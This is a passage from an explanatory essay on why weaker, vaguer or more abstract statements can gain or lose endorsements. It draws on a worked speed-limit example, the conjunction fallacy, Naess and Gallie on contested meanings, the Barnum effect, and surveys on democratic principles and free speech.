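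In the experiment on Mr. P., different people judged the two versions, much as different people might sign two versions of a petition. "The limit should be 20 because children cross there" is a stronger claim than "The limit should be 20", but it could still attract more signatures if people think the reason is good. The proof rules this out, so anyone who relies on it has to assume that readers don't react this way.

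It is less clear how much this weakens the argument, because Tversky and Kahneman measured judgments of probability, not endorsements. At a congress in 1982, professional forecasters put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year at 0.14%. Others put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47%. The second estimate should not be higher, since it includes the same break, but hardly anyone would have endorsed either prediction. The Linda ratings are a more serious problem because the averages fell on either side of the scale's midpoint, at 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Someone who endorses whatever they think is more likely than not might well endorse only the stronger statement.

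The mistakes also depend on the kind of detail. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the statements correctly. In another problem, 96 Stanford students ranked possible results for a runner called Peter, whose best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. 76% of them ranked running a fast second half and finishing in under 4 minutes as more probable than one of those two results. But nobody ranked "under 4 minutes" above "under 4 minutes 6 seconds". It is easy to see that the second includes the first, just as "20 or 30" includes "20".

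People also make fewer errors when they think about individual cases. One group estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. 65% gave the higher figure for the men who met both conditions. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each category, only 25% made this mistake. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and did not claim to have measured how common such errors are. On their evidence, the proof should be fairly reliable when a drafter visibly widens a range or adds an alternative, but much less reliable when weakening a claim means deleting the part that made it convincing.

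### Claims too weak to be worth endorsing

Honest reporting can fail because people care about what an endorsement suggests as well as what the statement says. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity governed by maxims. In Tversky and Kahneman's summary, the maxim of quality requires a speaker to say only what is true, and the maxim of quantity requires her to say all of the truth that her listener needs to know. Listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, so if a resident says that the limit should be 20 or 30, her neighbours will assume that she doesn't know which.

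Some psychologists think this explains part of the Linda result. Participants who see "Linda is a bank teller" beside the longer statement may assume that the shorter one would have included feminism if it applied. If so, they take it to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist, and choosing the longer statement is not a mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman had considered this, and introduced the rating scale partly because people who rate each statement separately have no reason to read the shorter one so narrowly. The result hardly changed. They also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said no. Dulany and Hilton (1991), in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, examined how participants in four of the tasks interpreted the shorter statement. They argued that judging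 the longer statement more probable is a fallacy only if the participant took the shorter one to cover both cases, feminist and not. If they are right, some participants did not reason badly, but a drafter's weaker sentence would still get less support than the stronger one.

The maxim of quantity also gives people a reason not to endorse a truism. Tversky and Kahneman's example is the statement that inflation will continue as long as prices rise, which is true by definition but uninformative. They suggest that a speaker who is uncertain about the world should choose the message with the highest expected value, which is its information value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true.

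Suppose that a resident gives 20 a probability of 0.5, 30 a probability of 0.4 and 40 a probability of 0.1, and has ruled out 10. If we measure information simply by the number of limits excluded, her options look like this:

| The limit should be ... | Probability | Limits excluded | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 20 or 30 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
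| 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Her best choice is "20 or 30". The two weaker statements are safer, but they give her neighbours too little information. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of someone who sees an animal moving in the dark. Calling out "dog" is better than calling out "beagle", which would be rash, or "animal", which would be far too cautious.

If people chose what to endorse in this way, a weaker statement could easily get fewer endorsements than a stronger one. In the extreme case, each resident would sign only the strongest claim she accepts. "20" would still get 3 signatures, but "20 or 30" would get only the 2 from people undecided between those limits, and nobody would sign "20, 30 or 40" or the tautology. In the belief-function formula, each statement would get only its own m(A), without the contributions from smaller live sets.

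This extreme case is unlikely when somebody else has written the statement. Grice's maxims apply to people who are choosing what to say, so a survey respondent asked to agree or disagree with a fixed sentence can agree without suggesting that she has nothing more precise to add. A petition can include a line stating that its signatories agree on at least this much, which removes the suggestion. A resident who refuses to sign "The limit should be 10, 20, 30 or 40" presumably finds it pointless rather than false, so she still accepts the weaker claim even though she won't endorse it.

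A survey about evolution suggests that people sometimes decline to endorse a substantial claim. In 2018, the Pew Research Center (2019) randomly assigned American adults to two versions of a question. One group first chose between the statements that humans have evolved over time and that they have existed in their present form since the beginning of time. Only those who chose evolution then answered a question about God's role. About two-thirds of the whole group said that humans had evolved, and 31% said that they had always existed in their present form.

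The other group chose from three options: humans had evolved with no involvement by God or a higher power, had evolved through processes that God or a higher power guided or allowed, or had always existed in their present form. In this group, 80% chose one of the two evolution options and 18% said that humans had always existed in their present form. Christianity Today's *A Poll on Theistic Evolution* reports that 48% said God had a role in evolution and 33% said God had none. Both evolution options entail that humans evolved, yet the share of people who chose one of them was about 13 percentage points higher than the share who endorsed that weaker claim on its own.

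Pew Research Center tentatively suggests that some religious people believe in evolution but feel that saying so without mentioning God would put them on the secular side of a cultural divide. The effect was especially large among white evangelical and Black Protestants, which fits this explanation. But an earlier experiment is evidence against its simplest version, that religious people only need a chance to declare their faith first. In 2006, Pew asked half of its respondents about their belief in God before asking them about evolution. It made no difference, with 50% accepting evolution in one group and 51% in the other.

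The longer list may also have introduced some respondents to a position they had never considered, in which case the assumption that beliefs stay fixed would fail. Or some respondents may have taken "humans have evolved" to mean that humans evolved without God, because the other option resembled the Book of Genesis. They would then have answered honestly, but about a stronger claim than the researchers intended.

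## How one sentence can carry a different meaning for each reader

The proof that weakening a claim never loses it a supporter relies on everyone taking a sentence to rule out the same possibilities. If people read the sentence differently, everyone in the village can sign it even though none of them reads it as weak.

### A sentence that all ten residents accept

Suppose somebody proposes, "The limit should keep children safe." Each resident takes this to mean the limit, or pair of limits, she already has in mind. The resident who is certain the limit should be 10 thinks a faster car couldn't stop in time if a child ran out. The one who is certain it should be 40 thinks lower limits make drivers overtake, and that overtaking is the real danger outside a school.

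| Number of residents | Limits allowed on their reading | Limits excluded on their reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20 | 10, 30, 40 |
| 2 | 20, 30 | 10, 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 10, 20, 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 20, 30, 40 |
| 1 | 30, 40 | 10, 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 10, 20, 30 |

All ten residents accept the sentence. Each takes it to exclude at least two limits, and the average is 2.7. A sentence's *shared content* is what every reader takes it to rule out, and this sentence has none. Nine residents take it to exclude 10, for example, but the tenth takes it to require 10.

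"The limit should be 10, 20, 30 or 40" excludes nothing either, but it is merely underspecified, and anyone who signs it can see that it leaves the whole question open. A resident who signs the sentence about children thinks she has endorsed a particular limit, say 20, and she may think her neighbours have endorsed it too. People sometimes refuse to endorse a truism because it seems pointless, but the sentence about children loses no support for that reason, since nobody reads it as a truism.

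### Why different readings don't add shared content

A group can't jointly exclude more with flexible wording than with a plain list of alternatives. Let L be a resident's live set and R the set of limits that the sentence allows as she reads it.

1. If she accepts the sentence, then L ⊆ R, by consistency.
2. The shared content includes a limit only if that limit lies outside every resident's R.
3. So if everyone accepts the sentence, any limit in its shared content also lies outside every resident's L.

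The strongest claim that everyone accepts already excludes every limit that is in nobody's live set, so a sentence that everyone signs cannot have more shared content than that claim. For example, if the resident who is certain of 10 moves away, the other nine all read the sentence about children as excluding 10. They could have excluded 10 just as well by signing "The limit should be at least 20."

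Suppose also that one of those nine wants 20 but admits that 10 would keep children safe too. She still accepts the sentence, but on her reading it allows 10, so the readings no longer share any content. "At least 20" would still have excluded 10, and all nine would have signed it.

### Preciseness is not strength

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess (1912–2009) studied differences in meaning with questionnaires, asking people whether pairs of statements meant the same to them. Radler, in *Arne Naess' Meta-Philosophy*, reports the definition of "more precise" that Naess gave in 1953. If I(a) is the set of interpretations of an expression a, the definition amounts to:

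a is more precise than b if I(a) is not empty, everything in I(a) is also in I(b), and I(b) contains something that I(a) does not.

"The limit should match the one by the savings bank" is more precise than "The limit should match the one by the bank" because it rules out a riverbank. Naess called this kind of change *precization* and pictured it as a branching tree. "The limit should keep children safe" might branch into "A driver should be able to stop if a child runs out" and "Collisions of any kind should be rare". Each could branch again, the first, for example, into statements that specify different stopping distances.

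Imprecision is different from weakness. If everyone understands "The limit should be between 20 and 40" in the same way, it is as precise as a sentence can be, although it excludes only one limit. Making a sentence more precise by removing an interpretation can't reduce what all the remaining interpretations exclude, so its shared content grows or stays the same. For example, "by the bank" excludes 10 and 40 on both interpretations, while "by the savings bank" also excludes 30.

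An ambiguous sentence wins less support than one that names both limits. If each resident reads "the bank" in whichever way suits her, five accept the sentence: the three who are certain of 20 and the two who are certain of 30. Adding "savings" leaves only the first three. A drafter who noticed the ambiguity would do better to write "The limit should be 20 or 30", which has the same shared content and also suits the two residents who can't choose between those limits. They can't accept the ambiguous sentence because each of its meanings commits them to a single limit.

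Naess used the term *depth of intention* for how finely a person distinguishes between possible meanings. People who have never thought hard about a subject often use its terms in their least precise sense. Two neighbours who have never asked themselves what "safe" means may have no reading definite enough to choose between speeds, so their readings may not differ at all. Each will form a definite reading only when the council proposes a number. The worked example simplifies this by giving every resident a definite reading from the start.

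### Whether agreement on a word is real agreement

In *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, Naess (2005) imagines a person P who makes a claim to another person, Q, who says "yes" or "certainly", or just nods. P has only this response to go on, and it would be the same if Q had understood a different claim. Naess uses the term *pseudo-agreement* for cases where two people assent to the same words but not to the same proposition.

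After the Second World War, "democracy" seemed an obvious example of a word that meant different things to different people. Bertrand Russell (1953) wrote that people in the West generally took it to mean that ultimate power lay with the majority of adults. East of the Iron Curtain, in his hostile description, it meant military dictatorship by a small minority who called themselves democrats. UNESCO had asked scholars from both sides about the word and published the results in McKeon's *Democracy in a World of Tensions* (1951). Naess worked on this inquiry and, with the political scientist Stein Rokkan, analysed where the replies agreed and disagreed. None of the replies opposed democracy, but the contributors differed a great deal over what it was.

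T. D. Weldon, as Doughty (2014) recounts in *Democracy as an Essentially Contested Concept*, thought that words like "democracy" only express pleasure or displeasure, and called them "hurrah" and "boo" words. On that view, people who all endorse democracy share a feeling of approval, but their agreement has no content.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, defended words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice". He argued that people will always dispute the proper use of such concepts and that no argument can settle these disputes, but that they are "perfectly genuine". His model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. Each team has its own style, with one relying on speed, for example, and another on direction. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best, and they try to win over everybody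 else.

Democracy fits this model because people can rank its several parts differently. For some, the main thing is that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others put more weight on an equal chance for every citizen to reach political office, or on continuous participation at all levels. Gallie accepted that this makes the word ambiguous, at least initially. One person may call a political arrangement democratic with one description in mind, and others may agree while thinking of different ones.

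So far this is what Naess described. But Gallie added that people who use a contested concept know that others use it differently, and have some idea of the others' criteria. The ten residents don't know that they use "safe" differently. If they did, they could still sign the sentence, but none would believe it had settled the limit.

Gallie also considered the objection that a contested concept might just be two concepts that people have confused. He answered that the rival users must all recognize the authority of the same original example, or *exemplar*. In the game, all the teams developed their styles by imitating the same earlier players. In politics, rival democrats claim to continue the same tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and many look back to the French Revolution.

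This may not be enough, because an exemplar is a case that everyone agrees the word covers, while shared content requires a case that everyone agrees it excludes. The democratic tradition does exclude some cases, since people who claim to continue it would presumably all refuse to call a hereditary aristocracy democratic. So East and West shared some content, but not enough to settle the question that divided them. Gallie himself doubted that competitive elections were strictly necessary for democracy, although he thought the West's reliance on them had done no harm.

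Later writers have interpreted Gallie's thesis itself in different ways. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, blames this on the thesis's obscurity.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished the *concept* of justice from *conceptions* of it. People who hold different conceptions, he argued, can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and that their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because each person uses her own principles to decide what counts as "arbitrary" and "proper".

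Similarly, the residents might all accept that a safe speed limit keeps the risk to children acceptably low, but disagree about which risks to count and how low is low enough. Their agreement still has some content, because all ten would probably say that the sentence about children rules out having no speed limit at all outside the school. But they would not all say that it rules out any particular one of the council's four options. A sentence like this may rule out a lot, but mostly things that nobody in the argument wants.

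Rawls and Gallie disagreed about what further argument could achieve. Gallie thought people commonly used two conceptions of social justice, one based on merit and the other on cooperation to give everyone who takes part a worthwhile life. He did not believe any general principle could decide between rival uses of such a concept. Rawls argued for preferring his own conception to its rivals, so for him agreeing on the concept could be a first step towards agreeing on more.

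Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, applied a similar idea to machines and called it "interpretative flexibility". *The Social Construction of Technology* traces this concept to earlier work in the sociology of science. One of Pinch and Bijker's main examples is the bicycle. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, understanding the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s requires seeing it as different groups did, including manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling.

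The air-filled tyre shows how such groups can converge. *The Social Construction*, university course notes from UMSL, explains that few people liked the tyre at first because it was ugly and difficult to engineer. Its promoter, Dunlop, thought it was the best way to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. The tyre won them over because it was faster. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*. It happened here because people changed their minds about which problem the tyre solved.

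People who disagreed about the purpose of an air tyre still ended up with the same tyre, so for cyclists their agreement was real. Residents who all vote for a speed limit of 20 also get a limit of 20, even if one is worried about children and another about noise. If they instead all endorse "The limit should keep children safe", they have agreed on the words but still haven't chosen a limit.

Naess himself later used vague wording on purpose. He helped to found deep ecology, an environmental movement based on the view that nature has value in itself, and wrote a platform of principles for it. Radler explains that Naess worded these principles as vague slogans so that people with very different religious or philosophical premises could identify with them. Naess wrote that his key terms acted "more like headings or like flags, than expressions of ideas". Supporters could then make the slogans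 more precise in their own ways. Radler objects that the slogans are less neutral than they seem, because people must already have derived them from a philosophical position, even one they have not yet worked out.

The platform is consistent with Naess's warnings about pseudo-agreement as long as its supporters know that they accept it for different reasons. Someone who signs a platform to join a movement may need to share little with the other signers beyond the slogans. But if she took the signatures as evidence that everyone supported a particular policy, she would be making the mistake Naess described.

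### Thirty-nine identical personality sketches

A well-known classroom experiment seems to show readers supplying their own meanings. Forer (1949, *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about topics like their hobbies and secret hopes, and promised each a personality sketch. A week later, every student received a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book Forer had found at a news-stand.

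The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect):

| Rating | Number of students |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 |
| 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 |

The average rating was about 4.3. The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every student raised a hand and the class burst out laughing.

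Later researchers called this the *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed their studies, most of which followed Forer's design and reached the same conclusion. In one, participants gave a standard sketch an average rating of 4.38 when it came from a psychologist and 4.05 when it came from an inexperienced student. In another, the average ranged from 4.22 to 4.54, depending on whether the sketch supposedly came from an interview or from one of two kinds of personality test. Most participants in these studies were university students, so it is less clear how other people would respond.

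Forer attributed his result to the statements' "universal validity", meaning that they were true of nearly everyone, and not to students reading them differently. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and all 38 were probably right. On this explanation, the statements were weak and could have meant the same thing to every student. The students' mistake was to treat a description of people in general as evidence that the test had revealed something about them in particular.

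Dickson and Kelly report that other psychologists think the explanation is more complicated, and that the wording of some statements lets readers project their own interpretations onto them. Forer's statement that the reader has a lot of untapped ability might make one student think of the piano and another of mathematics, or both might take it to mean only that they could achieve more than they do. Forer asked the students whether the statements were true but not how they understood them, so we can't tell from his figures which happened.

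In 1972, Snyder and Larson told some participants that a sketch had been written specifically for them and told others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated the same words as more accurate, and most later studies found the same. Because both groups read the same statements, the fact that these are true of nearly everyone can't explain the difference. Being told that the sketch was written for them may have led people to read it as describing particular events in their own lives, but it may also have made them more willing to trust the test.

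Other results suggest that readers recognize weak statements when asked. In a 1984 study by Harris and Greene, students rated a standard sketch as more accurate than their real test results, but also as less individual. In several other studies, though, participants rated "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people separate accuracy from uniqueness only if the question draws attention to the difference. The Barnum effect is therefore good evidence that people accept loosely worded descriptions, but poor evidence that they do so by giving them different meanings. People probably accept some statements because they say little, and others because each reader interprets them differently.

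### When readers expect the worst

Readers can also take a vague sentence to mean something they fear. Suppose the council recently tried to close the school road to cars, and now it proposes that the limit should keep children safe. The four residents who have ruled out everything below 30 may suspect that the council means 10. If so, they will refuse to sign, and support will fall from ten to six. If all the residents assumed that the sentence meant a limit they had ruled out, nobody would sign it. "The limit should be 20 or 30" would have seven supporters in each case, because suspicion doesn't change which limits that sentence excludes.

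This is a serious objection to the idea that flexible wording reliably wins support. A flexible sentence can get more or fewer signatures than its content warrants, and the drafter doesn't control which.

Research on the Barnum effect gives some indirect evidence that readers can take the same sentence differently. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people accept favourable personality sketches more readily than unfavourable ones. The one study they found that reported no difference relied on judges' ratings of participants' comments instead of asking the participants directly. Two studies found that people's acceptance of a negative statement depended on whether the sketch as a whole was positive or negative. People were also more willing to accept unfavourable sketches from a high-status source. So people's acceptance of the same wording can depend on the rest of the sketch and on who delivers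 it.

These findings have limits. Making a sketch less flattering can also make it less true of most people, which would reduce acceptance regardless of the meaning readers gave it. The participants also had little to lose by accepting a sketch, whereas someone who endorses a proposal may have to live with the consequences.

A charitable reading probably depends most on what the reader believes about the author's intentions. Supporters of an unclear political candidate likewise have to guess what the candidate intends. Who will apply the sentence also matters. A resident on the road committee can sign with some confidence because she will help decide what "safe" means in practice.

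Whether a reader should sign also depends on how bad the feared reading would be. Suppose a delivery driver thinks there is an 80% chance that the council means a limit of 30, which he would like, and a 20% chance that it means 10, which would make him lose his route. If his signature decides the matter, and losing the route would be more than four times as bad for him as a limit of 30 would be good, he should refuse, even though he thinks the council probably agrees with him.

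### Asking people to judge the same cases

Since signatures don't show how people have read a sentence, the practical test is to give them specific cases and ask whether each one fits it. The residents would answer as follows:

| If the council chose ... | Say it fits "20 or 30" | Say it fits "keep children safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |

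All ten residents agree on which limits fit "20 or 30", including the three who reject it. All ten endorse "keep children safe", but they disagree about every limit when asked whether it fits. A sentence's shared content consists of the limits that nobody says fit, and "keep children safe" has no such limits. The test also distinguishes a flexible sentence like this one from an empty one such as "10, 20, 30 or 40", for which all ten would say that every limit fits.

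Doughty found that politicians, public servants and activists meant different things by "democracy". He gave them questionnaires and sorting tasks, then used statistical analysis to identify four patterns in their responses. *Procedural democrats* cared most about fair rules, *market democrats* about growth and low taxes, *values democrats* about traditional morality, and *participatory democrats* about government acting for the people and not for the wealthy.

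According to Doughty, these groups would judge the same events differently. A procedural democrat would ask whether the defendant in a criminal trial had been treated fairly, while a values democrat would want a severe punishment for a morally offensive crime. A market democrat would judge a budget by whether it reduced debt, and a participatory democrat by what it did for poorer citizens. These are Doughty's illustrations, not measured responses, but they show what sort of cases to use. All four groups could endorse "The budget should be democratic", but a vote on an actual budget would soon divide them.

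The choice of cases affects the result. If the only case were a road with no speed limit, the residents would seem to agree about child safety. The cases should therefore include the options people are arguing about. Even then, unanimous answers show agreement only on the listed cases.

People may also give different answers because they disagree about facts. Two residents may both take "safe" to mean that a driver can stop within the length of the school crossing, but disagree about how far a car travels while braking. If the question states the stopping distance at each speed, that disagreement should disappear, and any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about meaning. Dong and colleagues' DELTA measure applies the case test to statements from public deliberation.

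Some people sign a statement without any definite reading of it, which is a harder problem. A resident who has never thought about what "safe" requires will have to decide when somebody asks her about 30 mph, and her neighbours' answers may influence her decision. It is better to collect answers separately, before any discussion. These answers will show how people would apply the sentence now, which may be more than they had in mind when they signed it.

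## Abstract principles and concrete cases: which attract more agreement

All ten residents of the village endorse keeping children safe, but they disagree about every speed limit the council could choose. Political scientists have found something similar when they ask voters about democracy. *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) tests the claim, which many theorists had made without evidence, that a democracy needs nearly all its citizens to agree on its basic principles.

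### What voters in two cities agreed on

Prothro and Grigg randomly sampled 1% of the registered voters in each of two university cities, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. These voters were better educated than most Americans. Prothro and Grigg doubted that people who agreed on abstract principles would agree much on concrete cases, and they deliberately chose people who seemed especially likely to prove them wrong.

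Their interviewers asked about five abstract principles. One was that democracy is the best form of government. Two concerned majority rule: that a majority vote should decide who holds public office, and that "every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." The other two were that minorities should be free to criticize majority decisions and free to try to win over the majority. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of respondents agreed with each principle, and agreement hardly varied with city, education, income, age or party.

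The interviewers also asked about ten concrete propositions. Prothro and Grigg had worked out which answer to each one followed from the principles.

| Proposition | Answer that follows from the principles | Where most voters gave the opposite answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Both cities |
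| White people should stop a legally elected Black mayor from taking office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should stop a legally elected Communist mayor from taking office | Disagree | Both cities |
| A doctors' association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities |
| A speaker may attack churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
| A speaker may call for government ownership of railroads and big industries | Agree | Neither |
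| A Communist may make a speech favouring Communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| The city should not let a Black person run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| The city should not let a Communist run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities |

Agreement stayed below 90% on all ten statements in both cities. On six of them, voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

### The taxpayers' referendum

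Prothro and Grigg spelled out the reasoning behind the question about taxpayers:

1. Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy.
2. People who don't pay taxes are citizens.
3. So people who don't pay taxes should be allowed to vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects.

They took it as obvious that such a referendum is a matter of government policy. Anyone consistent who accepts all this must also accept the conclusion. The principle covers every citizen, so it is a much stronger statement than the conclusion, which covers only one group of citizens and one kind of vote. The proof that weakening a claim never loses it a supporter implies that at least as many people should have accepted the conclusion as the principle.

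At least 94.7% of the voters accepted the principle, while at least 75% in each city wanted to keep non-taxpayers out of the referendum. Even if everyone who rejected the principle also favoured the restriction, at least 94.7 + 75 − 100 = 69.7% of the voters accepted the principle and rejected its consequence.

A principle with no exceptions can't have more consistent supporters than its least popular application has. So at most a quarter of the voters consistently supported the literal claim that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. This leaves the question of why nearly all the voters agreed with it.

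### Doubts about the survey

Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, pointed out that Prothro and Grigg had studied only two small cities. He found McClosky (1964), in *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics*, more convincing. McClosky used a national sample and also found that support for democratic ideals fell when people had to apply them. He found that politically active people held to the ideals more firmly than the general public did.

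Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, argued that both studies used "carelessly constructed" questionnaires that relied on a narrow idea of democracy and ignored its history. He also objected to political scientists' conclusion that the educated and active minority protects democracy and that wider participation would endanger it.

Some of the ten propositions seem open to Femia's complaint. Prothro and Grigg argued that the principle of equal influence supports the doctors' association, since doctors are citizens and may try to influence policy. But a voter could reasonably think that a well-organized bloc gives doctors more than an equal chance, and so reach the opposite answer from the same principle without being inconsistent. A voter might also let a Communist argue for his opinions without thinking that this includes a right to run for mayor. The taxpayer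 case is more straightforward, although some voters may have assumed that every adult pays some tax, so the restriction would exclude hardly anyone.

The form of the questions may also have affected the results, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. For all five principles the democratic answer was to agree, but for six of the ten applications it was to disagree. A habit of agreeing would therefore raise the share of democratic answers on the principles and lower it on those six. This habit can't explain all the results, because most voters in both cities rejected the bloc vote, where the democratic answer was to agree. Voters also gave the democratic answer relatively often on the two propositions about Black candidates, where that answer was to disagree.

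Agreement with the principles probably also depended on which answers people could choose. UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Citizen Attitudes about Democratic Values and American Democracy* (2017), a national online survey of 1,000 adults, repeated two of the principles word for word and included "neither agree nor disagree" as an additional answer.

| Principle | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
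| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing public officials by majority vote | 75% | 16% | 10% |
| Freedom for minorities to try to win majority support | 62% | 29% | 10% |

Among those who took a side, 88% agreed with the principle about majority vote and 86% with the one about minorities. The two surveys are 57 years apart and sampled different kinds of people, so the neutral option can't account for the whole difference. But many people who would agree with a principle if pressed may have no strong view about it.

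People's answers about a concrete case can also differ from their actions. In Tallahassee, 42% of the voters surveyed said the city should not let a Black person run for mayor. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for that office, and white residents had made no effort to stop him.

None of these doubts explains the taxpayer result, where the gap is about 70 percentage points and the reasoning from principle to case is short. Voters might have attached unstated exceptions to the principle, or failed to notice what followed from it. Or the concrete question might have aroused an attitude that the abstract one did not.

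### Silent exceptions

People often say "everyone" when they mean "everyone, within reason." Suppose a village council asks its ten residents who should be allowed to speak at public meetings. Three would bar a property developer, three would bar a fox-hunting campaigner, two would bar a former councillor convicted of fraud, and two would let anybody speak.

| Statement | Residents who accept it |
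| --- | --- |
| Anyone may speak, with no exceptions at all | 2 |
| The developer may speak | 7 |
| The campaigner may speak | 7 |
| The former councillor may speak | 8 |
| Anyone may speak, with each resident making her own exception | 10 |

The strict principle has fewer supporters than any of its applications, as the proof requires. But if the council simply asks whether anyone should be free to speak, all ten may say yes, each with her own exception in mind. They all still take the sentence to mean that the council can't silence the baker or the schoolteacher, but this shared meaning doesn't protect any of the three people whom somebody wants to silence.

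Prothro and Grigg noticed that the inconsistency depended largely on taking the principle literally. They wrote that restricting the vote to taxpayers might be good policy, and that cities often did so, but that it was inconsistent with the "unqualified" principle. Voters who were used to such rules may never have thought of the principle as unqualified. They may have taken it to mean that every citizen should have an equal say in matters that concern everyone, and thought that the people who pay for a project should decide on it.

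Making exceptions isn't necessarily hypocritical either. McClosky mentions the view that nobody can enforce any one democratic principle absolutely without infringing others. If voters elect a Communist who intends to abolish elections, majority rule now conflicts with majority rule in the future. Someone who would stop him from taking office may be wrong about the danger but could still value both majority rule and free elections.

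Recent surveys suggest that many people who support free speech in general would make exceptions to it. More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech* reports that over 90% of Americans in 2024 considered freedom of speech an essential part of being American. In 2018, about three in four agreed that people should be able to say what they think "even if it offends other people". The quoted words rule out an exception for offensive speech, which may be why fewer people agreed. The comparison is rough because the questions were asked in different years, and people can call free speech essential to being American without saying how far it extends.

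When Florida State University's IGC (2025) asked Americans directly about an exception to free speech, 37% thought speech should sometimes be restricted if it conflicts with inclusivity, while 43% disagreed. In the same survey, 59% thought some speech could be as damaging as physical violence.

People who name the same exception may still mean different things by it. According to the Cato Institute, 80% of liberals but only 36% of conservatives consider it hateful or offensive to say that illegal immigrants should be deported, while 39% of conservatives and 17% of liberals call it hate speech to say that the police are racist. So a liberal and a conservative could both endorse "free speech, except for hate speech" and disagree about which speech it protects. In a poll reported in The Argument's *16 thoughts on our free-speech poll*, 70% of Trump voters and 77% of Harris voters said that colleges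 should not let "white supremacists" speak, but one of the writers suspected that the two sides would disagree about who fits that description.

### Consequences that people do not draw

A voter could also accept the principle literally without noticing that it covers the referendum. An interviewer who asks fifteen questions in a row gives people little time to work out what their answers imply. McClosky cites research on the Army–McCarthy hearings of 1954 as evidence that some people fail to see how democratic principles apply to concrete situations.

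Prothro and Grigg favoured an explanation of this kind, concluding that educated people were more familiar with the logical implications of the principles. On all ten propositions, highly educated voters gave the democratic answer more often than any other group, and the difference remained after allowing for city and income. Answers to the question about restricting the vote to well-informed people also support this explanation. Educated voters would presumably have lost least from the restriction, but they opposed it much more often than anyone else, so self-interest doesn't explain their answers.

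But besides teaching people to draw conclusions, education might also make them more tolerant or teach them which answers sound respectable. Education also made little difference to the most puzzling result. Among highly educated voters, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted to restrict the referendum to taxpayers. Seeing that "every citizen" includes citizens who don't pay taxes is no harder than seeing that it includes citizens who are badly informed. If educated voters could see one, they could probably see the other, which makes it more likely that they had an exception in mind.

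### Attitudes that only the concrete case arouses

A question about free speech for Communists also measures attitudes toward Communists. Prothro and Grigg inferred that voters who would not let a Communist speak were hostile to Communism, not to free speech, since they supported free speech in general. If so, their feelings about Communists decided their answers, and they may still have understood the principle.

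The UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion tested the effect of naming names. It randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions of a question. One version described a situation in general terms, and the others named a person or group that either conservatives or liberals would be expected to favour. Here are the results for three of the questions:

| Judgment | Version | Democrats who agreed | Republicans who agreed |
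| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleges should let controversial figures speak | Nobody named | 49% | 53% |
| | Ann Coulter, conservative | 44% | 72% |
| | Michael Moore, liberal | 59% | 56% |
| A president should not openly criticize judges | Nobody named | 78% | 38% |
| | Donald Trump | 88% | 53% |
| | Barack Obama | 26% | 70% |
| A group may rally again after some members chant insults | Nobody named | 73% | 54% |
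| | Black Lives Matter | 83% | 49% |
| | The alt-right | 66% | 65% |

We would expect some of these results from the proof. Letting all controversial figures speak includes letting Ann Coulter speak, and 72% of Republicans supported letting her speak, compared with 53% who supported the general rule. Naming a case can therefore raise agreement as well as lower it. Among Democrats, support was five percentage points lower for Coulter than for the general rule, but that difference could easily be chance because each version went to about a third of the sample.

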